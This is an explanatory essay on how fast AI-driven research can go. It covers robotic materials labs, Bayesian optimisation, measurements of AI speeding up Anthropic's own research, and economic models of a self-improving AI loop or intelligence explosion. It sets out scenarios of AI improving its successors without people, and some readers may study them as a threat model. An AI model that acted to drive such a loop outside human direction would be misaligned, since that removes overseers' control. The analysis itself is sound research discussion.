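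Experiments on solid metals take longer. Rock-Torcivia (2026) reports in *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab* that Radical AI's laboratory makes and measures more than 25 alloys a day, and saves time by planning new experiments while still measuring the last sample. The article also repeats a claim that AI helps researchers discover 44% more materials. That number probably comes from a 2024 paper that MIT disowned the following year, saying it had no confidence in the data.

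At Tohoku University in Japan, a new robotic system heats pieces of metal, X-rays them and tests their strength. It takes about 13 minutes per piece, not counting the heat treatment, according to ACN Newswire's *Automated platform accelerates research on metallic materials* (2026). If the heat treatment takes two hours, eliminating those 13 minutes would shorten the trial by only about a tenth. The system's developers plan to add software that chooses the next treatment.

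People still do much of the work. They choose the goals and the range of recipes. In *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, Sisson (2026) describes laboratories that run around the clock while students repair them remotely. A laboratory meant to need no operators opened in Shanghai in July 2026, beginning with a five-day trial (Lin, 2026, *China opens first unmanned AI-driven laboratory in Shanghai*).

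These laboratories improve their own work mostly through the data they collect. A record of past reactions can shorten the next search, but brighter nanocrystals don't make PoLARIS's pumps any faster. A-Lab recorded 88 reactions between pairs of compounds during its 17 days. When a new recipe led to a mixture it had already recorded, it could skip the rest of that recipe, which removed up to 80% of the possible trials for some targets.

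### Choosing the next trial

A-Lab's planning program uses information about chemical reactions, but most self-driving laboratories use a more general method, Bayesian optimization. *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs* (2025) calls it the most widely used way to pick the next experiment.

1. The laboratory runs a few varied trials.
2. A statistical model uses the results to predict how every untested recipe would score, and how uncertain each prediction is.
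3. A formula combines the prediction and the uncertainty into one number for each recipe.
4. The laboratory tests the recipe with the highest number, adds the result to the model and repeats.

Suppose the model predicts a brightness of 80 for recipe A, give or take 2, and 74 for recipe B, give or take 10. One common formula adds the uncertainty to the prediction, which gives 82 for A and 84 for B. The laboratory tests B, because B might be much better than anything tested so far. If B scores only 70, the model lowers its predictions for similar recipes and becomes more certain about them, and the laboratory probably tests A next.

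To measure how much this helps, researchers compare it with a reference method, such as choosing recipes at random. The acceleration factor is

AF = (trials the reference method needs) / (trials the algorithm needs)

for the same result. Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, collected the published values and found a median of 6, with a range from 1.3 to 100. A random search needs 69 trials for an even chance of hitting a recipe in the top 1%, so at the median an algorithm would need about 12.

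Most of these comparisons are against weak alternatives. In the comparison with the highest factor, the algorithm needed 100 trials to match 10,000 random ones, but chemists don't choose their experiments at random. In a simple test with only the temperature to adjust, human experts took 13 or 14 trials to find the best value and the algorithm took ten. Another group compared an algorithm with 50 expert chemists trying to raise the yield of a reaction. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments. By the fifteenth, the algorithm had overtaken them, and within 50 experiments it found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did.

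Only seven of the 33 values that Adesiji and colleagues list come from comparing two real series of trials. In most of the rest, the algorithm searches a table of old results that is already known to contain the best answer. In one impressive real comparison, a laboratory at Boston University looked for the toughest design of a small printed structure. Its algorithm used 18 times fewer experiments to find a design that beat the best of 600 on a regular grid.

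The advantage over random search tends to grow with the number of variables, which is encouraging because laboratories most need help with large search spaces. It is greatest after about 10 to 20 experiments per variable and then fades, since a long enough random search also finds good recipes.

A sixfold saving is very valuable to a laboratory, but by Weitzman's arithmetic, growth in the number of pairs soon cancels it. Pairs increase with the square of the number of ideas, so going from 100 ideas to 244 produces six times as many pairs. The algorithm would have to keep improving as the search space grows to offset this.

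### What more furnaces can do

Suppose a conventional search needs 600 trials of one day each. If an algorithm cuts that to 100 trials, a robot completes each one in an hour, and ten run at once, the search would ideally take ten hours instead of 600 days. In practice these savings interfere with one another, because a laboratory that starts ten trials at once has to choose all ten before seeing any of their results.

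*Budgeted Batch Bayesian Optimization With Unknown Batch Sizes* (2017) notes that parallel trials suit laboratory work in which a whole batch takes as long as a single test. But if the software picks the ten recipes with the highest scores, they may all be close to the same predicted best. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) describes several remedies, such as picking recipes one at a time and lowering the scores of those similar to any already in the batch. The laboratory may also have to wait for the slowest trial in the batch. If nine trials take an hour and the tenth takes ten hours, nine furnaces stand idle for nine hours. The laboratory can refill each furnace as soon as it is free, but then it has to choose the next recipe without the slow trial's result.

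Parallel trials are less useful than serial ones when each result can guide the next test, even if every test is chosen perfectly. Suppose a chemist knows that a compound forms above some temperature within a range of 1,024 degrees, and wants to find that temperature to the nearest degree. With one furnace, the best plan is to halve the range with each test, which takes ten tests. With three furnaces, the chemist can cut the range to a quarter in each round, which takes five rounds and 15 tests. Tripling the number of furnaces therefore only halves the time.

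| Furnaces | Rounds needed | Total tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 5 | 15 |
| 31 | 2 | 62 |
| 1,023 | 1 | 1,023 |

So using 31 furnaces instead of one makes the search only five times as fast, and finishing it in a single round takes more than 100 times as many tests as running them one after another.

This is also an easy case, because the chemist can list every possible test in advance. When A-Lab first tried to make one compound of calcium, iron, phosphorus and oxygen, the powders formed two intermediate compounds with very little energy left to drive the final step. A-Lab then chose ingredients that formed a different intermediate with almost ten times as much energy left, and the yield rose by about 70%. Running both experiments at the same time would have required guessing which intermediates would appear. If each trial could turn out in ten ways, and each outcome called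 for a different next trial, covering three steps in advance would take 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 trials instead of three. Covering six would take 111,111. This also works only if someone has thought of all the outcomes, which is hardest in the research where the results matter most.

### Ovens, batteries and factories

Of the 17 targets that A-Lab failed to make, 11 involved slow reactions. The researchers reground some of the products by hand, heated them to higher temperatures, and made two more of the targets. A-Lab's software could not plan either step at the time. Longer heating would probably have helped too, but doubling the four-hour heating time would have roughly halved the number of recipes each furnace could try. *Generative design of inorganic materials* (2026) still lists high temperatures, complex processing and multi-stage fabrication among the main obstacles to automating this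 kind of work.

Zhiling Zheng, a chemist quoted in WashU's *Some assembly required, with machine learning* (2026), says chemists are often more interested in making materials than in predicting them. He works on metal-organic frameworks, porous crystals with possibly millions of variations. His group's AI agents started from about 4,000 published changes to the crystals' organic parts and used simulations to find ten new designs that should collect water from air better than the best aluminum-based frameworks. An ordinary laboratory could make all ten, even if each one took weeks.

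Ageing tests are harder to shorten, because the only way to be sure how long a battery lasts is to wear it out, and some batteries are meant to last ten years. In 2020 Peter Attia of Stanford and colleagues looked for ways to charge a battery quickly without wearing it out. Testing all 224 candidate charging patterns until the batteries wore out would have taken more than 500 days, but they finished their search in 16. Their equipment tested 48 batteries at a time, Bayesian optimization chose which patterns to test, and a statistical model predicted each battery's lifetime from its first 100 charges.

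The prediction saved a lot of time, but it was possible only because researchers had already run more than a hundred similar batteries to failure. A battery with a new chemistry may wear out in a way that doesn't show in its first 100 charges. Then, as Kelly would have expected, someone has to wait for the first ones to fail before the model can shorten the tests of the rest.

A material that passes these tests still has to be made in a factory. The time heat takes to reach the middle of a powder rises with the square of the powder's depth, so a layer ten times as deep needs about 100 times as long. A recipe that works in a small crucible may therefore leave the middle of a large batch unreacted, and engineers then have to change the recipe or the furnace and repeat many of the tests. The larger equipment may take years to build, and a company may decide that a new factory is not worth the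 cost, as in Yudkowsky's example of the improved battery.

According to Rock-Torcivia's article, developing a material usually takes 10 to 20 years, and AI could reduce this to one or two in some cases. Faster discovery alone can't save that much time if testing and scaling up take most of it, so a laboratory would also have to choose materials that are easier to test and manufacture. A-Lab's method has an advantage here because it makes several grams at a time from solid powders, which manufacturers already know how to handle in bulk.

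## AI research done with AI

A better AI model may be better at AI research, whereas a better alloy doesn't help anyone find new alloys. A team at an AI company thinks of a change to a model's design, data or training, writes the code, runs an experiment and decides what to try next. Its existing models now help with all of these steps, including coming up with ideas and choosing experiments, which Engelbart's mouse could not do. Most of the experiments are computations that don't require anyone to dig a tunnel or heat a powder, so a software agent can start one as soon as it has the result of the last.

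### Trials that run on computers

Some of these trials take seconds. Whenever Anthropic releases a version of Claude, its AI model, it asks Claude to speed up code that trains a small AI system. Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again. The average result was about three times as fast as the original code in May 2025, and 52 times as fast by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. Anthropic warns that these multiples depend on how much the original code could be improved, and that real training runs have not sped up nearly as much.

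Training a leading AI model usually takes weeks or months. The computer adjusts the model's internal numbers in small steps, and each step starts from the result of the one before, so extra chips can speed up a step but can't run all the steps at once. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. Results from large training runs can therefore arrive every month or two, though each run may have started long before the previous one ended.

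Researchers also have to wait for chips, which they share with paying customers and with the large training runs. If they need more computing power than their company owns, they have to wait for someone to manufacture more chips. Testing what a new model can do also takes time. By the spring of 2026, Claude could complete software tasks that take a person at least 16 hours, about as long as any task in the standard test. To measure a better model, people have to write longer tasks and time experts doing them. Some results can only come from use outside the company, such as whether customers get more done with the new model.

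### Eight times as much code

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day to the company's software as in 2024. Claude wrote more than 80% of that code. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

People also use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one kind of error a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Probably nobody would have spent four years on them, so the fixes were worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's usual work. Partly for this reason, METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, asks about "value" and "speed" separately in its surveys, and it notes that such extra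 tasks can inflate estimates of speed (METR, 2026).

How much research an eightfold increase in code represents depends on whether code can replace the rest of a researcher's work. In July 2026, METR calculated two extreme cases that would both produce this increase. In the first, code is of little use without the other work, so researchers move their time to that work as coding gets faster. AI would have to make coding at least 23 times as fast for them to produce eight times as much code, and their total output would rise 2.75-fold. In the second, code can replace most other work, so researchers spend nearly twice as much time coding, and AI would only have to make coding 4.2 times as fast.

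Asking researchers how much AI helps them doesn't settle the question, because people are poor judges of this. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with AI as without. *The Novelty Bottleneck* describes METR's 2025 trial, in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, with AI allowed on a random selection. They were 19% slower with AI but believed they had been 20% faster. The AI tools of early 2025 were much weaker than today's, so the trial is weak evidence about current speeds, but there is no obvious reason why people would have become better at estimating them.

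When METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, 30% to 50% of the programmers it surveyed said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The trial probably missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most. Such trials also get harder to run as the tools improve, because fewer programmers are willing to work without them.

Anthropic has also tested Claude's judgment. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether Claude's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. The judge preferred the suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. But in 127 other moments, when the researcher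 had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If good and bad choices were equally common, the judge would have preferred the April model's suggestion about 42% of the time.

### Two years of progress in one

The best evidence about a whole company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. From mid-August to late October, METR's researchers studied Anthropic's internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed its staff. They concluded that, over one year, Anthropic had improved its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, the rate had risen 1.9-fold, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

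Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. METR is confident that the company did not simply increase its training computing power faster than before. People were still in charge and used AI mostly as an assistant.

In informal polls, staff estimated that the latest internal model made them up to 12 times faster. METR gave these estimates very little weight, because staff had put little thought into them and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company equally faster. If the 12-fold figure were right and the company's pace had doubled, then by Amdahl's law about 45% of the original work would not have sped up at all, and even an infinite speed-up of the rest could have raised the pace only 2.2-fold. Anthropic has found that code review is one such slow part,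 because people can't review new code as quickly as Claude writes it.

The assessment's index is made up of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on other work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look faster by comparison. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is clear only if one includes unreleased models. With public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with no lasting change in pace.

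Outsiders can't check most of the evidence, because Anthropic removed much of what METR had found most useful. Co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster, in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The missing parts include METR's analysis of bottlenecks. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind several times.

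Any claim that the rate of progress has doubled also depends on the scale used to measure it. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen in roughly a straight line. Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, so the same programs' odds of winning have improved exponentially. Similarly, a rate that doubles on one index of AI capability could change by more or less on another.

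### Choosing experiments

Faster coding helps less if researchers run the wrong experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models choose experiments, separately from how well they write code. It used eight research problems, such as selecting training data or improving a model's resistance to hostile users. A "Researcher", either an AI model or a human expert, described each experiment in words. An AI system called the "Coder", which was the same for every Researcher, then wrote the code, ran it and reported the result. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on a single advanced chip, and the Researcher could run only one experiment at a time.

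The 24 human experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two attempted each problem, and the best attempt set the standard. A model's multiplier is the computing time the expert needed to reach a score, divided by the time the model needed to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. At that rate, experiments that take an expert 40 hours of computing take the model about 17, so in these trials AI was already replacing some experiments with reasoning.

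The multiplier of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But their final scores relative to the experts had doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Both results can be right, because progress on a problem usually slows towards the end. Suppose an expert works for 40 hours and gets 96% of the way to their final score in the first 20. A model that is 5% better at every stage passes that final score after 20 hours, so its multiplier is 2, but it ends up only 5% ahead.

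*TasteVal* covers problems with quick feedback and a single score to improve. Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems, so the results don't show whether a model would have picked ones worth solving, which is much harder to test. Anthropic has another test, TASTE, which measures whether a model agrees with experienced researchers when it compares proposals for safety research. Human researchers agree with the test's answers only about 77% of the time, and nobody runs the rejected proposals to see whether they would have worked.

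### What unlimited labor could achieve

If AI makes research labor almost free, the supply of computing power for experiments may become the limit. Economists describe this with an elasticity of substitution, σ. When labor becomes 1% more expensive relative to computing power, a company that keeps its costs down raises its ratio of computing power to labor by σ%. A high σ means that one can easily replace the other. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* combines the two as

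F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where F is effective research effort, K is computing power for experiments, L is labor, including the labor of AI systems, and γ is the weight on computing power. Let γ be one half, and measure K and L in multiples of today's amounts. When σ is 0.5 and K stays at 1, the formula becomes

F = 1/(γ + (1 − γ)/L)

This is Amdahl's law, with the weight on computing power replacing the share of time spent waiting. With computing power fixed, ten times as much labor raises research effort only 1.82-fold, and unlimited labor at most doubles it. The table shows the gain for other elasticities, still with computing power fixed.

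| σ | 10 times the labor | 100 times | 1,000,000 times | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.69 | 5.33 | 14.1 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 10 | 1,000 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.33 | 30.3 | 250,500 | no limit |

For any σ below 1, research effort has a ceiling, but it can be high. The ceiling is 16 times the starting level at σ = 0.8 and would be 512 times at σ = 0.9. A laboratory with 16 times the research effort would change the field even if its progress later slowed.

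Whether the loop can then sustain itself depends on how research effort turns into better software. The paper assumes that

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

Here A is the quality of the algorithms, θ is a constant, and λ is below 1 if researchers who work in parallel duplicate some of one another's work. The exponent φ shows how existing progress affects further progress. If φ is below 1, percentage gains get harder to find as algorithms improve. Once AI can do all the research, better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, so L grows with A. Growth then runs away under these conditions:

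- if σ is above 1, when φ + λ is above 1;
- if σ is exactly 1, when φ + (1 − γ)λ is above 1;
- if σ is below 1, only when φ itself is above 1.

Suppose φ is 0.4, λ is 0.8 and γ is 0.5. If σ is above 1, the sum is 1.2 and the growth rate keeps rising. If σ is 1, the sum is 0.8 and the growth rate falls. If σ is below 1, only φ counts, so the total is 0.4. A φ above 1 is unlikely, because a fixed number of human researchers would then have made faster and faster progress. Instead, industries have needed more and more researchers to keep progress steady.

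The paper estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing had become much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used much more of it per employee. This gave an elasticity of 2.58, which would make a runaway loop possible. A second calculation counted experiments the size of a leading model instead of raw computing power. Leading models had grown so fast that each such experiment became more expensive, even as computing got cheaper. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labor achieves nothing without more large experiments.

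Neither estimate is strong. Both rest on only 27 data points, each for one company in one year. The companies' computing power for research wasn't publicly known, so the paper assumed it was always a third of what they used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption particularly affects the second estimate, which was meant to show how companies traded large experiments against labor. Under the assumption, the number of those experiments never changed. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89 with a different price for computing power. The paper calls this result qualitatively similar, but a value below 1 means the ceiling applies again.

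### Smaller experiments

Researchers can test some ideas at less than full size. If a company's research computing power is a third of what it takes to train its leading model, it can't run even one experiment that large. But if experiments a thousandth of the size are reliable, it can run 333 of them. Choosing better experiments also helps. If AI gets as much out of each experiment as Claude did in *TasteVal*, the laboratory has in effect 2.3 times as much computing power for experiments. With σ and γ both at 0.5, unlimited labor could then raise research effort 4.6-fold instead of twofold.

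A one-time gain of this kind raises the limit but doesn't remove it. If AI can use smaller experiments than people can but never gets better at it, the conditions for a runaway loop stay the same. The reply to the bottleneck argument therefore works only if AI keeps getting better at learning from small or few experiments. The rapid doubling in *TasteVal* suggests that this may be happening, but the slower growth in final scores is a reason for doubt.

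Results from small experiments don't always hold for large models. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible. The agents designed all their own experiments and closed 97% of the gap, using a total of 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. Their method did not transfer cleanly to models as large as the ones Anthropic sells.

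There is also some historical evidence that the benefit of an improvement can depend on the size of the model. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites researchers who retrained old kinds of model with and without particular improvements. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on model size contributed a factor of about 2,700, while changes that help equally at any size contributed a factor of only 2.6. A laboratory that tested ideas only on tiny models might have rejected some of the best ideas.

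### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

Tadepalli separates two kinds of AI progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power. Most models of self-improvement instead treat AI labor as one quantity, so that enough poor researchers can replace a great one, which Tadepalli finds implausible.

A runaway loop needs AI that can do almost all research tasks and also gets cheaper to run. If AI can do only half of the tasks, people have to do the rest, and under Tadepalli's main assumption about how tasks combine, even unlimited AI labor on the first half can raise research output no more than about sixfold. If AI learns to do almost everything but gets no cheaper to run, the company has to spread the same amount of AI labor over more tasks. A company with 1,000 people and enough computing power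 to match another 1,000 can then never exceed the output of 2,000 people.

Tadepalli estimates a return for each kind of progress. The return on efficiency is the number of times AI's efficiency doubles when total research to date doubles. Dividing recent efficiency gains of 0.92 a year, on a logarithmic scale, by 0.86 for the growth in research staff gives a return of 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1. The similar measure for capability is 3.45, based on the length of the software tasks that AI can complete half the time, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Each time that length doubles, AI can take over roughly 60% of the work that still needs people. If people now do half the work, they would do 20% after one doubling and 8% after two.

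When Tadepalli varied all the uncertain numbers together, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of cases. That figure is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges are rough and some of the data are poor. For instance, the task lengths come from 96 test problems, not from records of AI researchers' daily work. A clearer result is that efficiency had the lower return in 80% of cases. Estimates of how fast efficiency is improving range from about 9% to more than threefold a year, and learning the true figure would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the loop leads to an explosion.

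The model leaves out computing power for experiments. If labor can't easily substitute for experiments, the loop could therefore stop even if both of Tadepalli's returns were well above 1. The model also can't represent AI that is better than any person at choosing what to study, except as cheaper labor on that task. This omission may be important if the trend in *TasteVal* continues.

### Insight in sequence and lossy improvement

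*The Novelty Bottleneck* claims that insights come in sequence, and it applies this claim to new model designs and training methods. If so, running more copies of an AI doesn't help, but making each copy think faster does. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast as a person could do a year's thinking in less than four days, though it would still have to wait for training runs.

The paper assumes that insights come in sequence but doesn't show it. Amodei's view that most major discoveries in biology do not depend on one another counts against this assumption. Anthropic adds that fundamentally new ideas in AI arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Many agents can share that work. The paper also lists developments that would undermine its model. The most likely is AI that keeps learning during a task, so that fewer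 and fewer of its decisions are new to it.

In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI is becoming central to AI research but expects progress to be closer to linear than exponential. Explosive progress requires models to improve their successors without outside help, each improvement to be larger than the last, and the process to stay efficient as it grows. He thinks friction will break all three assumptions.

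The first source of friction is that AI works best when it has a single number to improve. The best human researchers balance many goals at once and get many ideas to work together. Lambert says over 90% of the difficulty in the last stage of training a leading model comes from gaining the final 1% to 3% of performance without making the model worse at something else. During his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, people expected software to take over the design of AI models, but such software never changed his job.

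Agents are also hard to use in large numbers. A researcher gains a lot by going from no agents to three or four. Some people can find useful work for 30 or 40, but Lambert doubts that many could think of 300 tasks every day. AI could assign the tasks instead, but he expects it to run short of new ones before long too, because similar models tend to have similar ideas. Finally, experiments can cost billions of dollars, so company leaders will keep arguing over who gets the chips and are unlikely to leave the decision to AI.

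METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has doubled is evidence against linear progress, at least so far. But both METR's index and *TasteVal* favor problems with clear scores, the kind of work Lambert expected AI to speed up. A stronger test would compare how long companies take to produce models that customers find clearly more useful, because that work includes balancing many goals.

### When the loop fades, grows steadily or runs away

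Suppose AI does all the research, efficiency is the only limit, and nobody duplicates anyone else's work. Let S be the total research done so far and r the return on efficiency, so that the efficiency of AI is proportional to S^r. More efficient AI does more research, which gives

dS/dt = S^r

in suitable units. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the rest go as follows.

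| Return, r | Second doubling (months) | First ten doublings (years) | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 14.3 | 24.6 | growth rate keeps falling |
| 0.99 | 12.1 | 10.3 | growth rate falls very slowly |
| 1 | 12.0 | 10.0 | steady exponential growth |
| 1.07 | 11.5 | 8.2 | infinite after about 23 years |
| 2 | 8.5 | 3.3 | infinite after about 3.4 years |

Tadepalli's central estimate of the return is 1.07. At that value, the self-improvement loop runs away in theory, but after ten doublings it is less than two years ahead of a loop that grows steadily. With a return so close to 1, people might live for decades with something between the two outcomes Yudkowsky considered likely, a stall or an explosion. If the return were 2, that period would last about three years.

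These equations assume that every small improvement speeds up research immediately. Ord compares this with a loop in which improvements arrive in rounds. Suppose capability starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its own square. In the continuous version, it reaches infinity after one unit of time. If each round takes one unit of time and adds the square of the current capability, capability goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42 and 1,806, and exceeds three million after five rounds. This is much faster than exponential growth, but capability remains finite after any number of rounds.

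Even if each round is shorter than the last, the rounds may not shorten fast enough to change this. If the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, more than 12,000 rounds fit into the first ten years, but infinitely many never fit into a finite time. They would fit if each round took half as long as the one before, as in Ord's toy model of chip design, but training runs, like the factory in that model, probably have a minimum length.

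Ord thinks progress will most plausibly start out exponential at the pace of human research, then accelerate as AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter. When the rounds can't get any shorter, growth would become exponential again at a much faster pace, then level off as the possible improvements run out. This leveling off could come early, because a company might reach the limits of its chips, its data or its basic type of model long before any limit on intelligence itself.

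Rising growth rates would not show that progress was heading for infinity. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on, it would grow faster than any exponential but stay finite at every date. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report how long their rounds take, because the length of a round strongly affects the outcome. He also notes that a loop can be dangerous without running away. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed then stayed constant, each year would still bring a decade of progress at the human pace.

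## Human science as evidence about an intelligence explosion

No one has yet seen an AI system build better successors without people, so writers who argue about an intelligence explosion look for the closest precedent. Many choose science, in which people have long used knowledge and tools to get more of both. Some expect AI to continue this process faster. Others point out that science has improved itself for centuries without exploding, and expect the same of AI. Yudkowsky thinks science is a poor guide because scientists could never redesign their own brains.

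### Three periods of growth

In *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (1998), Hanson fitted two million years of estimated world output with three periods of exponential growth: hunting, farming and industry. Output rose by a factor of a few hundred in each period, and it grew about a hundred times as fast in each period as in the one before. His later essay *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* gives doubling times of a quarter of a million years for hunting, a thousand years for farming and 15 years for industry.

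Hanson explains changes in the growth rate by two competing forces. Innovators use up the easy ideas, which slows growth, but a larger economy can explore more ideas, which speeds it up. A much faster period would need a remarkable new tool, and in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* he suggests that human-level machine intelligence would be one. Econlib (2008) quotes the article's forecast that, if the next change resembles the last two, growth will become 60 to 250 times as fast and the economy will double in somewhere between a week and a month. These figures don't match, because an economy that now doubles every 15 years would then double every three weeks to three months.

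The change itself could also be quick. According to Hanson's *Flexible Law Wins*, past growth rates jumped within a quarter of the previous doubling time. With today's doubling time of 15 years, that would be about four years. He thinks another jump is overdue, since growing a few hundredfold takes only about eight doublings, or 120 years at today's rate.

This record includes the effects of every tool and institution people have invented, and almost none of them changed the growth rate, which is a good reason to doubt any particular claim that a new tool will. But two past changes are very little evidence for forecasting a third. *A note on historical economic growth* says the same history could also be one continuous acceleration. Ord cites a 1993 study by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that the growth rate over the last million years was roughly proportional to population. If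 an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, an economy a few hundred times as large grows a few hundred times as fast, which is close to what Hanson's three periods show.

Hanson also expects the gains to spread. In the Hanson and Yudkowsky debate, he noted that the first successful form of life seems to have eliminated every rival, whereas the gains from farming and industry were shared much more widely. He credits the wider sharing mainly to information leaking between competitors. In a 2010 essay, he imagined geniuses who discover a deep theory of cities, build a far better New York, earn trillions from it and take over the world. Nobody worries about this, he wrote, because a good city depends on getting thousands of details right, and he thinks minds are similar. One difference is that AI developers can copy a model, change one part and see what happens, as they do every day,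 but nobody can do this with New York.

### A community of researchers

John Storrs Hall argued in *Self-improving AI* (2007) that science shows unlimited self-improvement is possible. He was answering AI researchers who called the idea the "bootstrap fallacy" because every program built to keep improving itself had soon stopped improving. He asked whether there is a level of ability, which he called universality, above which a learner can improve without limit. Chimpanzees are clearly below it, and perhaps most individual people are too.

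One argument against universality is that every learner needs a bias, an expectation about which patterns it will find. A strong bias makes learning fast but narrow. Hall replied that a scientific community can escape this problem even if its members can't. Many scientists have the wrong bias, but someone like Alfred Wegener, who argued for continental drift against most geologists of his time, may have the right one. Hall saw no upper limit to what science as a whole can learn. He reasoned that if engineers can build one machine as able as a scientist, they can build a community of them.

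This made Hall expect a slower takeoff. Many AIs would first have to reach the level of research scientists, who he estimated were about the top 1% of people. He also expected early human-level AIs to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". He was wrong about programmers, since AI now writes most of the code at leading AI companies. Assembling a community also looks easier than it did in 2007, because a company can run thousands of copies of a model as soon as training ends. But the copies have the same biases, and Hall's argument depends on scientists having different ones.

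### Many tools instead of one mind

In *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, K. Eric Drexler describes AI research as a network of people and specialized tools, many of which are AI systems that the same research improves. He thinks people have been wrong to picture recursive improvement as a single program improving itself. For example, training a neural network requires calculating how a small change in each of its internal numbers would affect its errors. Researchers once derived the formulas by hand for each type of model. Programs such as Theano automated this, so far more people could try new models, and some of them went on to build better tools.

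Drexler expects such gains to accumulate gradually, but his account doesn't rule out a fast finish. Suppose research has ten steps that each take a tenth of the time. Completely automating one step makes research 1.11 times as fast, and automating five doubles its speed. Automating nine makes it ten times as fast, and after the tenth, no remaining step limits the speed. Drexler agrees that removing one bottleneck changes little and that removing all of them would mean a revolution. He disagrees with Yudkowsky mainly about the result, which he thinks could be a set of tools that people direct instead of a single machine with its own aims.

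### Chollet's case that science is linear

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, accepts that science improves itself but concludes that AI won't undergo an intelligence explosion. In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), he argues that science advances at a roughly constant speed even though the number of scientists grew about tenfold in 50 years. In his judgment, physics advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than in the 50 years before.

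He explains this with a simulated field of 100 possible discoveries. Each has a random impact and takes a random amount of effort, both between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one at a time with 100 units of effort each, and choose the discoveries that give the most impact. On average the first achieves 801 units of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet concludes that impact falls exponentially, so science needs exponentially growing resources to keep a steady pace. An AI with fixed resources would slow down until it almost stopped.

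His numbers don't show an exponential fall, which would require the same ratio each time. The second researcher achieves 39% as much as the first, but the third achieves 79% as much as the second. Averaging over the random values gives a total impact after *n* researchers of about

816 × √n

until they have used up a third of the effort the whole field requires. This predicts 816, 338 and 259 for the first three, close to what Chollet found. With a square root, exponentially growing effort produces exponentially growing impact, at half the rate. An AI that works at a speed proportional to what it has already discovered would advance at a constant pace. It slows down later because the list of discoveries is finite, and Chollet assumes that the supply of new fields runs down in the same way.

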